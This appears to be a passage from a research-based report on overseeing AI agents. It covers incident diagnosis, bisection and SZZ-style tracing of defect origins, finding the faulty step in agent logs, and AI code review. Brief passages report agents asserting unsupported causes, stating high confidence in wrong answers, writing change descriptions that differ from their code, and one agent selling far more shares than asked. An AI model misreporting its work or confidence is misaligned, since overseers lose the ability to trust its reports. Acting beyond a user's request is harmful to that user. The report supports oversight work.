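In those four, the agent already had access to information that contradicted its first idea. For example, the setting that slowed the messages was in a configuration file in the repository, and the database library's documentation explains what a rollback discards. In a third incident, one process deleted rows that another was about to update. The agent first looked at a test environment instead of production, and it blamed an unrelated older problem. Pinto counts the lack of a clear environment label as missing access, but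 it could equally count as carelessness. A person also ran 25 database queries for the agent in that incident, out of 28 in the whole study.

Pinto's best argument is that evidence, not further thought, eventually corrected these errors, so better access to evidence would have corrected them sooner. That is plausible, but it can't be tested with this study. The study had no control condition in which the agent had fuller access or used a different model, and Pinto, who worked at the company and directed the agent, was the only person to classify the incidents. A DeepSeek model whose weights anyone can download served about 79% of the model calls, and Claude Opus served about 17%. Pinto didn't track which model made each wrong guess, and a stronger model might have avoided some of them.

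Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, varied how much of a trace models were given, using traces of AI agents' workflows rather than web services. In each faulty run, one step selected a valid reference to the wrong record. Every later step succeeded, and only a final check found that the program had updated the wrong record. With the full trace, five models found the step that introduced the mistake in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases. With only the fields that map directly to OpenTelemetry, a common telemetry standard, the models still detected almost every failure but located its origin in at most 0.5% of cases.

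Every model's score fell to zero when Zhu and Pu hid only the details of which reference a step had chosen. They had built the faulty runs in pairs that looked identical without those details, so no model could have told them apart. The result shows that models can't find the cause without decisive evidence, but not how often such evidence is missing in practice. Scores still varied widely when models had the full trace, so reasoning also matters a great deal once the evidence is there.

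Bi and colleagues gave agents full telemetry for 90 incidents from eight public datasets. Codex named the faulty component in 68.9% of cases with GPT-6 Luna and 87.0% with the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol. Having the same model reason for longer added only two to four percentage points. The stronger model was also more consistent. Over three attempts, it succeeded on some and failed on others for 7% to 8% of incidents, compared with 32% to 36% for GPT-6 Luna.

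However, Bi and colleagues excluded 56 of the 542 incidents they screened because neither a model nor an automatic check could find any evidence of the fault in the telemetry. Only better records would have helped an agent diagnose those incidents, whereas a better model helps when the evidence exists. Pinto's eight incidents seem to have involved both missing evidence and failure to use the evidence available, but they are too few to show which problem is more common.

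An overseer can't rely on an agent to notice when the evidence is insufficient. Zhu and Pu gave five models traces that fitted two different causes equally well and told them not to name a single cause without enough evidence. The instruction lowered the rate of unsupported answers by 12.5 to 48.6 percentage points in three of the models, but the other two still named a cause every time.

### Correct answers with incomplete explanations

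An agent can also name the right service without understanding how the fault spread. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, examined 5,000 investigations, in which ten combinations of agent and model each tried to diagnose 500 faults in a train-booking application. Each agent had to name the service at fault and list the links through which the fault reached other services.

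Lu and colleagues scored these lists with the F1 measure, which is twice the number of items shared by the agent's list and the true list, divided by the lists' combined length. Suppose a slow database delays the pricing service, which in turn delays the order service. An agent reports that the database delayed both services directly. It names all three components, so its component score is 2 × 3 / (3 + 3) = 1. But only one of its two links is right, so its link score is 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5.

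Even in investigations that named the right service, no combination of agent and model averaged more than 0.67 for links. Switching the research agent ThinkDepth.ai from Qwen3.5 Plus to Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the share of correct services from 79.2% to 90.0%, but its link score in correct cases rose only from 0.66 to 0.67. The links come from a summary each agent wrote at the end, so a few of the errors may be careless reporting. Still, an overseer who checks a diagnosis by following the agent's explanation would often find a wrong or missing step, even when the agent named the right service.

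Accuracy also depended on how many links separated the faulty service from the one that raised the alarm. With Qwen, Claude Code's accuracy fell from 89.5% at two links to 57.1% at five. ThinkDepth.ai with Sonnet scored 88.2% at two links and 85.7% at five, so a stronger model may largely avoid this drop. Judging by the percentages, only about 21 faults were five links away, so the comparison at that distance is rough.

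The researchers also read 154 failed ThinkDepth.ai investigations. Some agents never retrieved the decisive evidence, some misread it, and some settled on an explanation that the evidence didn't support. In 44% of the failures with Qwen and 30% of those with Sonnet, the agent took silence or missing data as a sign of health. An agent that made this mistake in the web shop would rule out the inventory service.

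Agents show a similar gap between answers and evidence in telecom networks. *CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 126 network faults to diagnose, some of which they could investigate only indirectly because the most useful command was unavailable. The best combination, Codex with GPT-5.5, got 47.6% of the diagnoses completely right and ran about half of the checks that experts listed as necessary. The benchmark accepts only one set of checks per fault, so some agents may have had good evidence that wasn't counted.

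Lu and colleagues used the failures they had found to build DiagGuard, an addition to existing agents. Before an investigation, DiagGuard gives the agent a profile of the available data and prompts it to watch for checks that agents often skip or misread. Before the agent commits to an answer, DiagGuard makes it compare that answer with the evidence it has gathered.

DiagGuard improved accuracy in all 14 combinations of agent, model and dataset tested, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. mABC, which had solved only 3.5% of the incidents without DiagGuard, gained the most. On the same 57 incidents, ThinkDepth.ai gained 3.5 points with one model and 7.0 with another, or only two and four more incidents. The most reliable result comes from a larger test of 400 incidents with five runs each, in which ThinkDepth.ai's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 52.5%.

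The agents had the same telemetry with and without DiagGuard, so they had been missing evidence they could already reach. This suggests that access isn't the only bottleneck. But DiagGuard didn't reduce one common mistake, misinterpreting signals about which of two services a fault spread from.

### Wrong data without an error

Some faults in *DataTrace*, the study of data pipelines, resemble the discount cache more closely. In one, a table supplies the previous day's exchange rates, and the pipeline uses them to convert payments before adding them up. A dashboard then shows revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million. This is silent data drift, in which a value is wrong but nothing raises an error.

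On average, seven commercial models found the root cause of 48% of the faults. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 68.8%. In a smaller trial, GPT-5 became less accurate as the cause moved from one step away to three, and weaker models declined more sharply, with GPT-5 mini falling from 58% to 28% and GPT-4o mini from 38% to 6%. In the main test, accuracy approached zero at five steps, though few of the faults were that far away.

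When GPT-4o mini was wrong, it usually named something between the symptom and the cause, about one step from the cause. At the wholesaler, that would mean naming the stored order prices instead of the stale cache. An agent that acted on this diagnosis might correct the invoices and leave the defect in place. GPT-5 mini named a cause in only 40% of runs in this comparison, but 88% of those were exactly right.

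In the main test, models diagnosed 36% of the silent faults, compared with 54% of those that raised an error or failed a test. The two groups contained different types of fault, so silence may not explain the whole difference. In the smaller trial, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini inspected about 96% of the relevant tables and other objects in the silent cases, but they had no failing test to work from and often ran out of steps before settling on a cause.

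An agent can check its ideas against a failing test by changing one thing and seeing whether the test passes. For a silent fault, an overseer can make the same kind of check possible by stating the correct value. For the discount cache, the pricing rule suggested earlier for property-based testing would be enough. Somebody still has to know that the current price is wrong, but they don't need to know why.

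Error messages also have a drawback, since they can let an agent diagnose a fault correctly without investigating. Of the correct diagnoses for faults with an explicit error, 23% came from agents that had inspected less than half of the evidence path, whereas every correct diagnosis of a silent fault met the benchmark's standard for evidence. The error text often revealed the cause. When a program renames a column, for example, the resulting error may name that column.

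Agents also ignored useful evidence they had permission to read. In a trial on ten databases, GPT-5 opened users' reports in only 3.5% of runs, even though they pointed to the affected area. In a separate trial, instructions to consult such reports and trace the fault upstream raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 46% to 71%. Giving an agent more access may therefore achieve little without guidance on what to look at.

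### Better records, safer queries and gradual rollout

Pinto proposes several remedies but didn't test them. One is a "flight recorder" that continuously saves lock waits and complete deadlock reports, so that the evidence still exists when an agent starts looking. Like a race detector's report, a complete deadlock report identifies both sides of the conflict. The company's database was already writing these reports to its log, so letting the agent read that log would have been an easy first step.

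Another remedy is a read-only service that lets an agent query the production system, for example to find which statement holds a particular lock. The service would record every query and work within the company's existing security controls. The agent would not have to release a probe just to look at something, or wait for a person to run each query. But each answer would describe the system only at the moment of the query, so the recorder would still be needed.

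Pinto also suggests replaying production traffic in a separate copy of the system, and having agents write down each hypothesis and the evidence that ruled it out. The team already kept a file of rejected explanations, which Pinto thinks takes the least effort of any measure.

Gradual rollout limits the damage when a diagnosis is wrong. The team sends a small share of live traffic to the new version, often called a canary, and compares its metrics with those of the old one. If the new version shows more errors under the same conditions, the change is probably responsible, and the team can withdraw it before most users encounter it. The comparison can identify the change that caused a failure, but not the faulty line.

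A small canary release is much worse at exposing timing defects than other defects. Suppose a new version would fail 100 times a day at full traffic, and the team sends it a random 5% of requests. If any single request can trigger the failure, the team will see about five failures a day. But if the failure is a deadlock between two requests that must both run the new code, the chance that both reach the canary is 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400. The team will then see about one failure every four days, so a one-day trial will probably miss the defect.

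Pinto's system sent most of its messages between 9 a.m. and noon, and some of its failures appeared only under heavy load, so a canary that ran only in the afternoon could easily have missed them. For changes to locking or threading, it makes sense to increase the canary's share of traffic in stages and include a busy period in each.

A gradual rollout wouldn't have caught the discount cache defect unless the rollout had lasted more than 40 days. Even then, one customer's slightly low prices would hardly have changed any average.

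A better record could have made the day-70 error much easier to diagnose. Zhu and Pu's results suggest saving the choice a program made and where that choice came from. If each order stored the discount applied, its source and the date of the cached copy, an investigator on day 70 would see a 10% discount from a copy made before day 40. The log would show that the account manager withdrew the discount on day 40. Comparing the two dates would lead almost directly to the missing line that should have cleared the cache. These fields would take a few extra bytes per order, but somebody has to think of recording them before anything goes wrong.

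## Can the change that introduced the defect be found afterwards?

Git, the usual version-control tool, records each change that people and agents commit to a program, along with its author, date and message. When a failure appears on day 70, an overseer can search this history for the change that introduced the defect. If an agent made the change, the overseer can then look for the point in the session where the agent went wrong.

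### Bisection

The standard way to find the change is bisection, which Git automates with `git bisect`. It needs a test that shows the failure, an older version of the program that passes and a newer one that fails. The tool tests the version halfway between them. If that version passes, the defect came in later, and if it fails, the defect was already there. Each test halves the number of candidate commits, so ten tests narrow 1,024 candidates to one.

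Eisenstadt's informant waited three hours each time for a simulation to crash. Testing 1,024 versions of it one by one would have taken 128 days, while bisection would have taken 30 hours.

Rebuilding old versions also takes time, so it helps to search recent commits first, since they usually include the one that introduced the defect. In *BISCEPTER*, Gao, Wüst and colleagues (2026) collected 8,172 bug reports from the compiler GCC, the Linux kernel and the database MariaDB in which developers had named the responsible commit. On average across the three projects, half of these commits were in the newest 0.69% of the history at the time of the report. In a project with 200,000 commits, that is the latest 1,380.

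Suppose there is a 75% chance that the culprit is among the newest 64 of the 1,024 commits. The first test should check the version just before those 64. If it passes, the search takes six more tests, or seven in total. If it fails, 960 commits remain and the search takes ten more tests, or 11 in total. The average is eight tests, compared with ten for ordinary bisection. BISCEPTER applies this idea at every step by halving the estimated probability rather than the number of commits. It needed about 26% fewer tests on average than ordinary bisection.

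The saving would probably be smaller for defects that lie dormant for months. Developers had already traced every bug in this collection, so it favours recent bugs that somebody could reproduce. Finding the change that introduced a defect can also take extra tests when that change is old, as in the example.

### What breaks the search

Ten tests are enough only if a bad version fails every time. Suppose a timing defect makes a bad version fail in only 30% of runs. The chance that it passes 12 runs in a row is 0.7¹², or 1.4%, and for 13 runs it is 0.97%. So it takes 13 runs per step to keep the chance of wrongly calling a bad version good below 1%. The whole search can then take up to 130 runs, though usually fewer, because a single failure shows that a version is bad.

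The risk also accumulates across steps. If all ten tested versions were bad, the chance of at least one wrong verdict would be about 9%, and one wrong verdict sends the rest of the search into the wrong half. Twenty runs per step would bring the total risk below 1%. A safeguard that needs fewer runs is to test the version just before the commit that bisection picked extra times at the end. If that version ever fails, the search went wrong earlier.

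Bisection assumes that every version before the change that introduced the defect passes and every later one fails. *Time Travel* (2025), which models `git bisect` formally, notes that unreliable tests break this pattern, so bisection is no longer guaranteed to give the correct answer. Stored data can also break the pattern. On day 70, the wholesaler's team might run the failing invoicing job on older versions of the code. The job would fail on all of them, even those from before the cache existed, because the order records already contain the wrong prices.

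Bisection would find the agent's merge on day 0 if the test started from clean data and included a withdrawal. But as with FORECAST, writing that test requires doing most of the diagnosis first.

Bisection also can't locate a defect more precisely than a single commit. Many teams squash each pull request into one commit when they merge it, so bisection might return a change as large as Devin's 36,537-line pull request, described earlier. Delta debugging could narrow this down if parts of the change still work without the rest.

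Branching histories can also make git bisect inefficient. *Theoretical analysis of git bisect* (2023) shows that in the worst case the tool tests about half of all commits, while the best strategy would test only a logarithmic number. Git bisect performs well when each merge joins only two branches.

A later change can also expose an existing defect. Suppose the wholesaler's program had no way to withdraw a discount when the agent added the cache, and a colleague added that feature on day 40. The test can't run on any earlier version, so bisection could trace the failure back only to the colleague's change. An overseer who accepted that result without question would never look at the cache.

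### From the fix back to its origin

Once a team has fixed a bug, it can trace the origin without running any tests. The usual method is SZZ, which takes its name from the initials of Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. It has four steps:

1. List the lines that the fix deleted or changed.
2. Go to the version just before the fix, where those lines still exist.
3. Run `git blame` on them, which shows the commit that last changed each line.
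4. Treat those commits as the suspected origins.

If a fix replaces a line that rounds discounts wrongly, for example, `git blame` on that line should show the merge in which the agent wrote it. But if somebody has reformatted the line since, `git blame` shows the reformatting instead. If the fix also tidies up unrelated lines, tracing those lines leads to changes that didn't cause the defect. If the fix only adds lines, as the repair of the discount cache would, there is no old line to trace.

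Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticSZZ*, measured how often these problems occur, using 2,102 bug fixes with 2,272 known origins. `git blame` led directly to 57.2% of the origins. Another 28.0% were elsewhere in the history, either before the commit that `git blame` showed or between that commit and the fix. For 14.1%, the fix only added lines. In over a third of the cases where the true origin was among the suspects, there was more than one suspect.

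When a fix only adds lines, a common fallback is to run `git blame` on the neighbouring lines. This led directly to the change that introduced the defect in 54% of such cases. At the wholesaler, it would lead to the last edit of the withdrawal code rather than to the cache.

### Agents that search the history

In 2026, three research groups gave this search to agents, which can follow a clue beyond the fixed lines.

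*LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026) presents SZZ-Agent, which is built on Claude Code. The agent first evaluates the candidate commits from `git blame`. If none fits, it bisects the history of the files that the fix changed. At each midpoint, it reads the code without running it and decides whether the bug is already there.

The bisection turned out to be unnecessary. In a simpler version, the agent gets the full list of candidate commits, sometimes more than 1,000, and searches it for short strings taken from the fix. In one case, the fix only added a missing check for a Linux kernel function, so SZZ had nothing to trace. The agent searched for the function's name and found the commit that introduced both the function and the bug.

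Shi and colleagues' tool, AgenticSZZ, builds a graph that links commits to the files and functions they changed, and an agent explores it. In *AGENTSZZ*, Lyu, Shi and colleagues (2026) let an agent search the whole repository with five Git tools. All three groups tested their agents on fixed bugs whose origins people had already identified, and removed any mention of those origins from the commit messages. The scores below are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

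| Method | Linux kernel | GitHub projects in C | GitHub projects in Java | Apache projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SZZ, as tested by Risse and Böhme | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| SZZ-Agent | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| SZZ-Agent, simpler version | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Original SZZ, as reported in the other two studies | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| AgenticSZZ | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
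| AgentSZZ | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The table doesn't show which agent is best, because Risse and Böhme used smaller samples and averaged their scores differently. Even the original SZZ scored higher in their tests. But every agent clearly beat the original SZZ. The best earlier method, in which a language model chooses among suspect commits from `git blame`, scored 0.64 on the Linux sample in Risse and Böhme's tests. Giving that method a stronger model hardly helped, so the agents' gain came mostly from letting them search.

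SZZ-Agent scored 0.81 on 100 kernel fixes published after its model's training data ended, so memorised answers don't seem to explain the results either. The search is also cheap, at about half a cent per fix for AgenticSZZ, one cent for AgentSZZ and 38 cents for the simpler SZZ-Agent.

When the change that introduced a defect had touched none of the files in the fix, AgentSZZ found it only 37% of the time, compared with 14% for the earlier language-model method. In one successful case, the fix was to a Linux storage driver. `git blame` led only to a mechanical clean-up, so the agent searched the repository for the function that the fixed lines called. It traced this function, which had since been renamed, to a rewrite of a shared library four years before.

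That approach might work for the discount cache. The repair adds a line that clears the cache entry, and this line contains the cache's name. Searching the history for the name would lead to the commit that created the cache. SZZ-Agent would miss that commit, because it considers only commits to the files that the fix changed, and the agent's merge didn't change the withdrawal code.

An overseer shouldn't rely on an agent's stated confidence in its answer. Lyu and colleagues examined 50 of AgentSZZ's wrong answers and found that the agent had reported high confidence in 40 of them. The most common mistake was to choose a plausible commit close to the one that introduced the defect.

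The studies also differ on what counts as an origin. AgentSZZ's instructions exclude commits that only expose an existing bug. Shi and colleagues include some of these, such as a changed setting that reveals a bug elsewhere in the program. If a colleague had added withdrawals on day 40, the origin would be the agent's cache under the first rule, but could be the colleague's change under the second. The first rule is more useful for finding the agent's mistake, but it is debatable whether the agent made one if nobody planned to allow withdrawals when it wrote the cache.

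All of these methods need a finished fix. Risse and Böhme leave open whether an agent could start from a crash report or a failing test instead. For now, SZZ helps people learn from a failure after the repair but can't help much with the repair itself.

### Which step of the session went wrong?

Once an overseer has found the responsible commit, they need to find out how it was made. The authorship records that Xia and Miller used, such as author names and agents' signatures, can show that an agent made it. But these records are incomplete, because a developer can commit an agent's code under their own name. A team could also store a session number, the model's name and the instructions with each commit. An overseer could then use `git blame` to trace a faulty line to the session that produced it.

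At each step, a session log usually records the agent's reasoning, its message, its action (such as a command or an edit) and the result, according to *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026). The 102 failed coding sessions collected for the paper average nearly 300,000 characters each. Tool output, such as long listings of code, often makes up more than 70% of a log.

The aim is to find the decisive step, the earliest one where a different choice would have turned failure into success. Wang and colleagues had two people mark this step in each session, counting an error only after the agent had settled on a wrong direction. In 30 sessions, the annotators then corrected the marked step and let the agent continue, and all 30 succeeded. This is good evidence that the marked steps mattered, though a correction somewhere else might have worked too.

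These sessions had all failed a test at the time, but the wholesaler's agent finished with every test passing. Its log would look like a success until somebody wrote the test with the withdrawal. Even then, the decisive step might be something the agent didn't do, such as searching for the other code that changes discounts.

Language models have been poor at finding the decisive step in a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, which contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best of three methods identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

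Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, tried to improve on this with AgentLocate. A judge model proposes which agent caused the failure and at which step. Three evaluators then check the proposal against the log and give their own answers, which AgentLocate combines according to their confidence. It also uses their comments to train the judge further. With a small Qwen model, AgentLocate found the right step in 38.1% of Who&When's short, automatically generated cases, twice the share of the best existing method.

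The benchmark's hand-crafted cases are longer, averaging 50 steps. When the judge read the whole log at once, its accuracy on these cases fell sharply with length:

| Length of log, in tokens | Correct step |
|---|---|
| Under 3,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 to 5,200 | 16.7% |
| 5,200 to 12,000 | 0% |
| Over 12,000 | 0% |

Each group seems to contain only about six cases, so the percentages probably represent three, one, zero and zero correct answers. Accuracy did not fall this way among the generated cases, which were mostly under 3,000 tokens. On the hand-crafted cases overall, reading the log one step at a time raised accuracy from 16.7% to 37.5%, or from four cases to nine.

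Newer and larger models should do better, but coding sessions are far longer. The sessions that Wang, Xie and Huo collected average about 70,000 tokens, assuming roughly four characters per token. A newer benchmark, *LongRCA Bench* (2026), has 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps, compared with 22 steps in Who&When.

AgentLocate and the methods it was compared with often wrongly attributed failures to agents that check results or retrieve information late in a run, because earlier errors first become visible there. A stack trace that ends in the invoicing code misleads a programmer in the same way.

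### Replaying part of a session

An overseer can check a suspected step by changing it and running the session again. But the language model may respond differently the second time, and files or databases may have changed since. *Chronicle*, a tool by Chawla and Koul (2026), reduces this problem by replaying only part of a session.

Chronicle records the input and output each time an agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses what to do next. This is much coarser than an rr recording, which can repeat every instruction. In a full replay, each of these calls returns its recorded output, so no model runs. In a partial replay, the developer chooses some calls to run live with new code, and the rest return their recorded output.

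In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a trade worth about $1,000, but the agent passes the dollar amount as a number of shares and sells 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. The developers then add a limit to the trading tool. Chronicle takes the agent's original request from the recording and sends it to the new tool, which runs live and should now refuse the trade. The recorded incident becomes a test that the team can run after every code change without paying for model calls.

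Chawla and Koul tested six such incidents, and in each one the partial replay failed with the original tool and passed with the repaired one. They also made 192 small changes to the repaired tools. The partial replays caught every change that let the recorded unsafe action through, while tests that replayed all the recorded outputs caught none, because they never ran the changed tools. Recording added 23 microseconds per call, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to answer.

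This shows that the mechanism works, but it doesn't show much about how it would perform in practice. The researchers wrote the incidents and repairs themselves, each agent took only three steps, and fixed outputs replaced the language models.

For a coding agent, a team would often want to change the instructions instead of a tool. The wholesaler's team could restore the session to before the agent wrote the cache and tell the agent to find every place that changes a discount. The model would have to run live from there, in a separate copy of the repository, because it might open files that the original session never did. Its answers would vary between runs, so the team would need several runs with and without the new instruction to tell whether it helped. Chronicle's tests don't cover this use.

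### What an overseer can do with the answer

Knowing the responsible commit first helps in working out the extent of the damage. The wholesaler now knows that the cache cannot have caused a wrong price on any order from before day 0, and that it should check every customer whose discount changed after that. Risse and Böhme similarly note that the origin of a security bug shows which released versions are affected.

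Finding the change that introduced a defect also suggests where to look for the same mistake. If the agent forgot to clear one cache, the team can check other caches it added, especially in sessions with the same model and instructions. This could reveal defects that haven't caused a failure yet.

The session log may show that the instructions need correcting. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent System Operations* that a failure can begin before an agent's first step, in an unclear task or a badly chosen role. The wholesaler asked for faster price calculations but didn't mention that discounts can change. A search for the agent's first wrong step could miss this omission, because the agent may have followed the request exactly.

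Finding the commit may not explain the failure. Bisection shows that a test passes before a commit and fails after it, but not why. In about 13% of the fixes that Lyu and colleagues studied, the responsible commit had changed none of the files that developers later repaired. The same is true of the cache, so anyone reading the agent's commit would still have to think of withdrawals, which the agent failed to do.

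## Can reading the code find the defect before anything fails?

Searching a program's history starts from a failure or a fix, but reading the code can find a defect before anything triggers it, however long it would have stayed dormant. The defect in the wholesaler's pricing code has been there since the merge, so somebody who reads the code on day 0 has as much information as somebody who reads it on day 69.

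To find the defect, the reader needs to know that a withdrawn discount should stop applying at once, and to know the code that withdraws discounts, which is in a part of the program that the agent never changed. The reader also needs enough attention to connect the two while reviewing a change in which every line works correctly on its own. A failure provides much of this. The day-70 error shows which two totals should have matched, and it gives the team a reason to spend days on one customer's prices.

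### Searching a whole program without a symptom

SWE-sweep, the benchmark of 4,068 known bugs in 100 projects, measures how well agents do without that help. Lieret and colleagues gave each agent up to 12 hours and 1,000 steps per project. A bug counted as resolved only if the program passed hidden tests for that bug and still passed the project's own tests.

The researchers kept only bugs that a reader could recognise from the intent and context in the repository alone, for example because the code contradicted its documentation. Three language models judged each candidate three times, and a single objection excluded it, which removed 40% of the candidates.

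GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, resolving 4.7% of the bugs, or about 190, at a cost of about $7,000, or $38 per resolved bug. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, resolved 2.5% for $224, and Claude Opus 5 resolved 1.3%. The best model resolved 13.4% of the bugs in projects with fewer than 100,000 lines of code, but 1.2% in those with more than 500,000.

On 20 of the projects, with 684 bugs, the researchers also gave agents various kinds of help:

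| What the agent received | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Names of the files to change | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| Exact lines to change | 19.2% | 10.7% |
| Exact lines, one bug per session | 39.2% | 31.3% |
| Users' reports | 75.3% | 36.8% |
| Users' reports and exact lines | 78.1% | 43.8% |
| Users' reports and exact lines, one bug per session | 87.3% | 82.9% |

In the sessions with one bug each, which give the clearest comparison, a user's report of what the program did wrong helped Sol far more than knowing exactly which lines to change. With only the lines, Sol scored 39.2%, and adding the report raised its score to 87.3%. When Sol already had the report, adding the lines raised its score by only about three points.

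Some of the reports probably contained more than a symptom, such as steps to reproduce the failure or a guess at its cause. A report would also help less if the symptom pointed to the wrong part of the program, as in the distributed systems that Jiang and colleagues studied. Still, these results suggest that waiting for a symptom gives an overseer a great deal of information, but it also means accepting whatever harm the failure does.

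SWE-sweep counts only bugs that somebody reported and the developers fixed, so an agent got no credit for repairing a real bug that nobody had noticed. Depending on the model, only 17% to 28% of the files that agents edited were ones the developers had changed to fix a known bug. The edits to the other files could have been anything from valuable repairs to needless changes, so the benchmark can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate.

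SWE-sweep also has no results yet for stronger models that are now available, including GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable models. These models may well find more of the bugs. In June, Anthropic suggested that customers could have Fable 5 review a whole code base, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026).

### Reviewing one change at a time

A reviewer at the merge has a much narrower task, with perhaps a few hundred lines to read and a description of what those lines should do. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how many bugs AI reviewers catch at this point. It used 1,000 past changes that had each introduced a bug, drawn from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge. The other half had surfaced later, and developers had fixed them in separate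 changes. The AI reviewer could explore the repository and run code, but it wasn't told that the change contained a bug.

Claude Opus 5 did best. Its five most important comments identified 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those that surfaced afterwards. A review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. Progress has been fast. Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, caught 47.7% of all the bugs, while Opus 5 caught 71.9%.

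The same model, Opus 5, resolved only 1.3% of the bugs in SWE-sweep, which also required a working repair, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But the gap is so large that having less code to read probably explains much of it. It makes sense to spend money on reading each change as it arrives instead of sweeping the whole program later.

The 64.2% figure is probably too high for distant defects. The researchers traced each later bug to its origin with SZZ, the method based on `git blame`, which excluded bugs whose fixes only added lines and would have excluded the discount cache bug.

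The study also found that the odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required other files, project knowledge or running the program. On 800 further changes from two large private repositories, scores fell by up to 25.5%. In these changes, 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, but this difference accounted for only about a fifth of the drop.

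The AI reviewers opened the file containing the defect in 95.6% of runs and commented on that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They mostly read and searched, running code in only about 8% of their steps. Opus 5 found one bug in the video downloader yt-dlp that other models had missed. It did so by fetching about 25 archived web pages and running the program on some of them.

An author's explanation of a change can also mislead a reviewer. In one change to Selenium, a browser-testing tool, a code comment and the pull request's description stated what a condition should do. The code did something else, but every model accepted it. Coding agents usually write such comments and descriptions themselves, and may describe what they meant to do rather than what they did. An overseer could have one reviewer work without the description, though that reviewer would lose the best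 statement of intent.

### How do human reviewers compare?

By definition, people had caught half of the bugs in this benchmark. Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the other half, so people and the model together caught 82.1%. The true shares are lower because these figures leave out bugs that nobody has found yet.

Human reviewers were better at catching problems that would make code hard to maintain, while AI reviewers were better at catching severe bugs and reliability problems. Both could review every change, but people often don't. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) report in *CodeReviewBench* that, in a sample of 518,000 merged pull requests that an AI tool had reviewed, more than half showed no human activity after the tool's comments.

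### How many false alarms do AI reviewers raise?

An AI reviewer can catch more bugs by commenting more, but then someone has to check the comments. In *CodeReviewBench*, experts examined 150 comments from AI review tools and judged that 60.7% identified real issues. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compared tools' comments with a fixed list of known issues and reported much lower figures. Claude Code, tested with two models, found 23% to 29% of the listed issues, but only 7% to 8% of its comments matched one. Codex found 5% of the issues, and 28% of its comments matched one.

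The two measures differ because a valid comment about an unlisted problem counts as a false alarm. When Zhang and colleagues checked another such list, of 136 issues, they found 41 groups of similar comments, each from at least three tools, raising concerns that weren't on it. So 7% probably greatly underestimates the share of comments worth reading, and 60.7% is likely closer.

An AI reviewer can write mostly useful comments and still miss most bugs. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) had AI reviewers read 174 past changes that had each introduced a known bug. Language models judged 78.0% of the comments by Google's Gemini Code Assist to be useful, but the tool caught only 8.1% of the known bugs. The best of the other reviewers, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, caught about a third. Those models are well behind Opus 5, but a team that judges its review tool by whether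 developers like the comments still won't learn how many defects the tool misses.

The rankings in *CodeReviewBench* have this limitation too. A comment counts as correct if the developer acts on it before the merge, so a defect that both the tool and the developer miss doesn't affect the score. (Two of the researchers work for companies whose tools the benchmark ranks.) However, the tools' combined score for accuracy and coverage was nearly 28 points lower on changes of 1,000 lines or more than on changes of 50 lines or fewer, almost entirely because they missed more. An overseer can therefore improve reviews by making agents submit smaller changes.

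Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found a verified fix within 30 days for 4.5% of agents' merges, or 45 in 1,000. A reviewer that caught 64.2% of those defects in its top five comments would find roughly 29. Somebody would have to read up to 5,000 comments, or about 170 for each defect found. Many of the other comments would be worth acting on for different reasons, but the one that identifies the defect could easily get lost among them. One remedy is to require a failing test with each serious comment. The reviewer then has to produce the symptom it predicts, and a wrong prediction uses machine time instead of a person's.

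### A caching bug that passed every check

A bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows that one reading of a change can miss a defect that a later reading finds. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes the bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. On March 26, Anthropic released a change to make it cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour of inactivity. The program was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, when the user came back.

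Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every later turn of the session, keeping only the most recent block. The model kept working, but with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. Users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. Like the discount cache, this was an efficiency change that went wrong only under a particular condition and produced plausible but worse results instead of an error.

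The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions. The company took over a week to find and confirm the root cause, and fixed the bug on April 10.

During the investigation, Anthropic reran its automated review tool on the faulty pull requests. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the repositories it needed for context, but Opus 4.6 didn't. The bug involved the interaction between Claude Code, the programming interface to the model and the model's reasoning feature, so a reviewer who saw only one repository could easily have missed it. Anthropic responded by letting its review tool read additional repositories.

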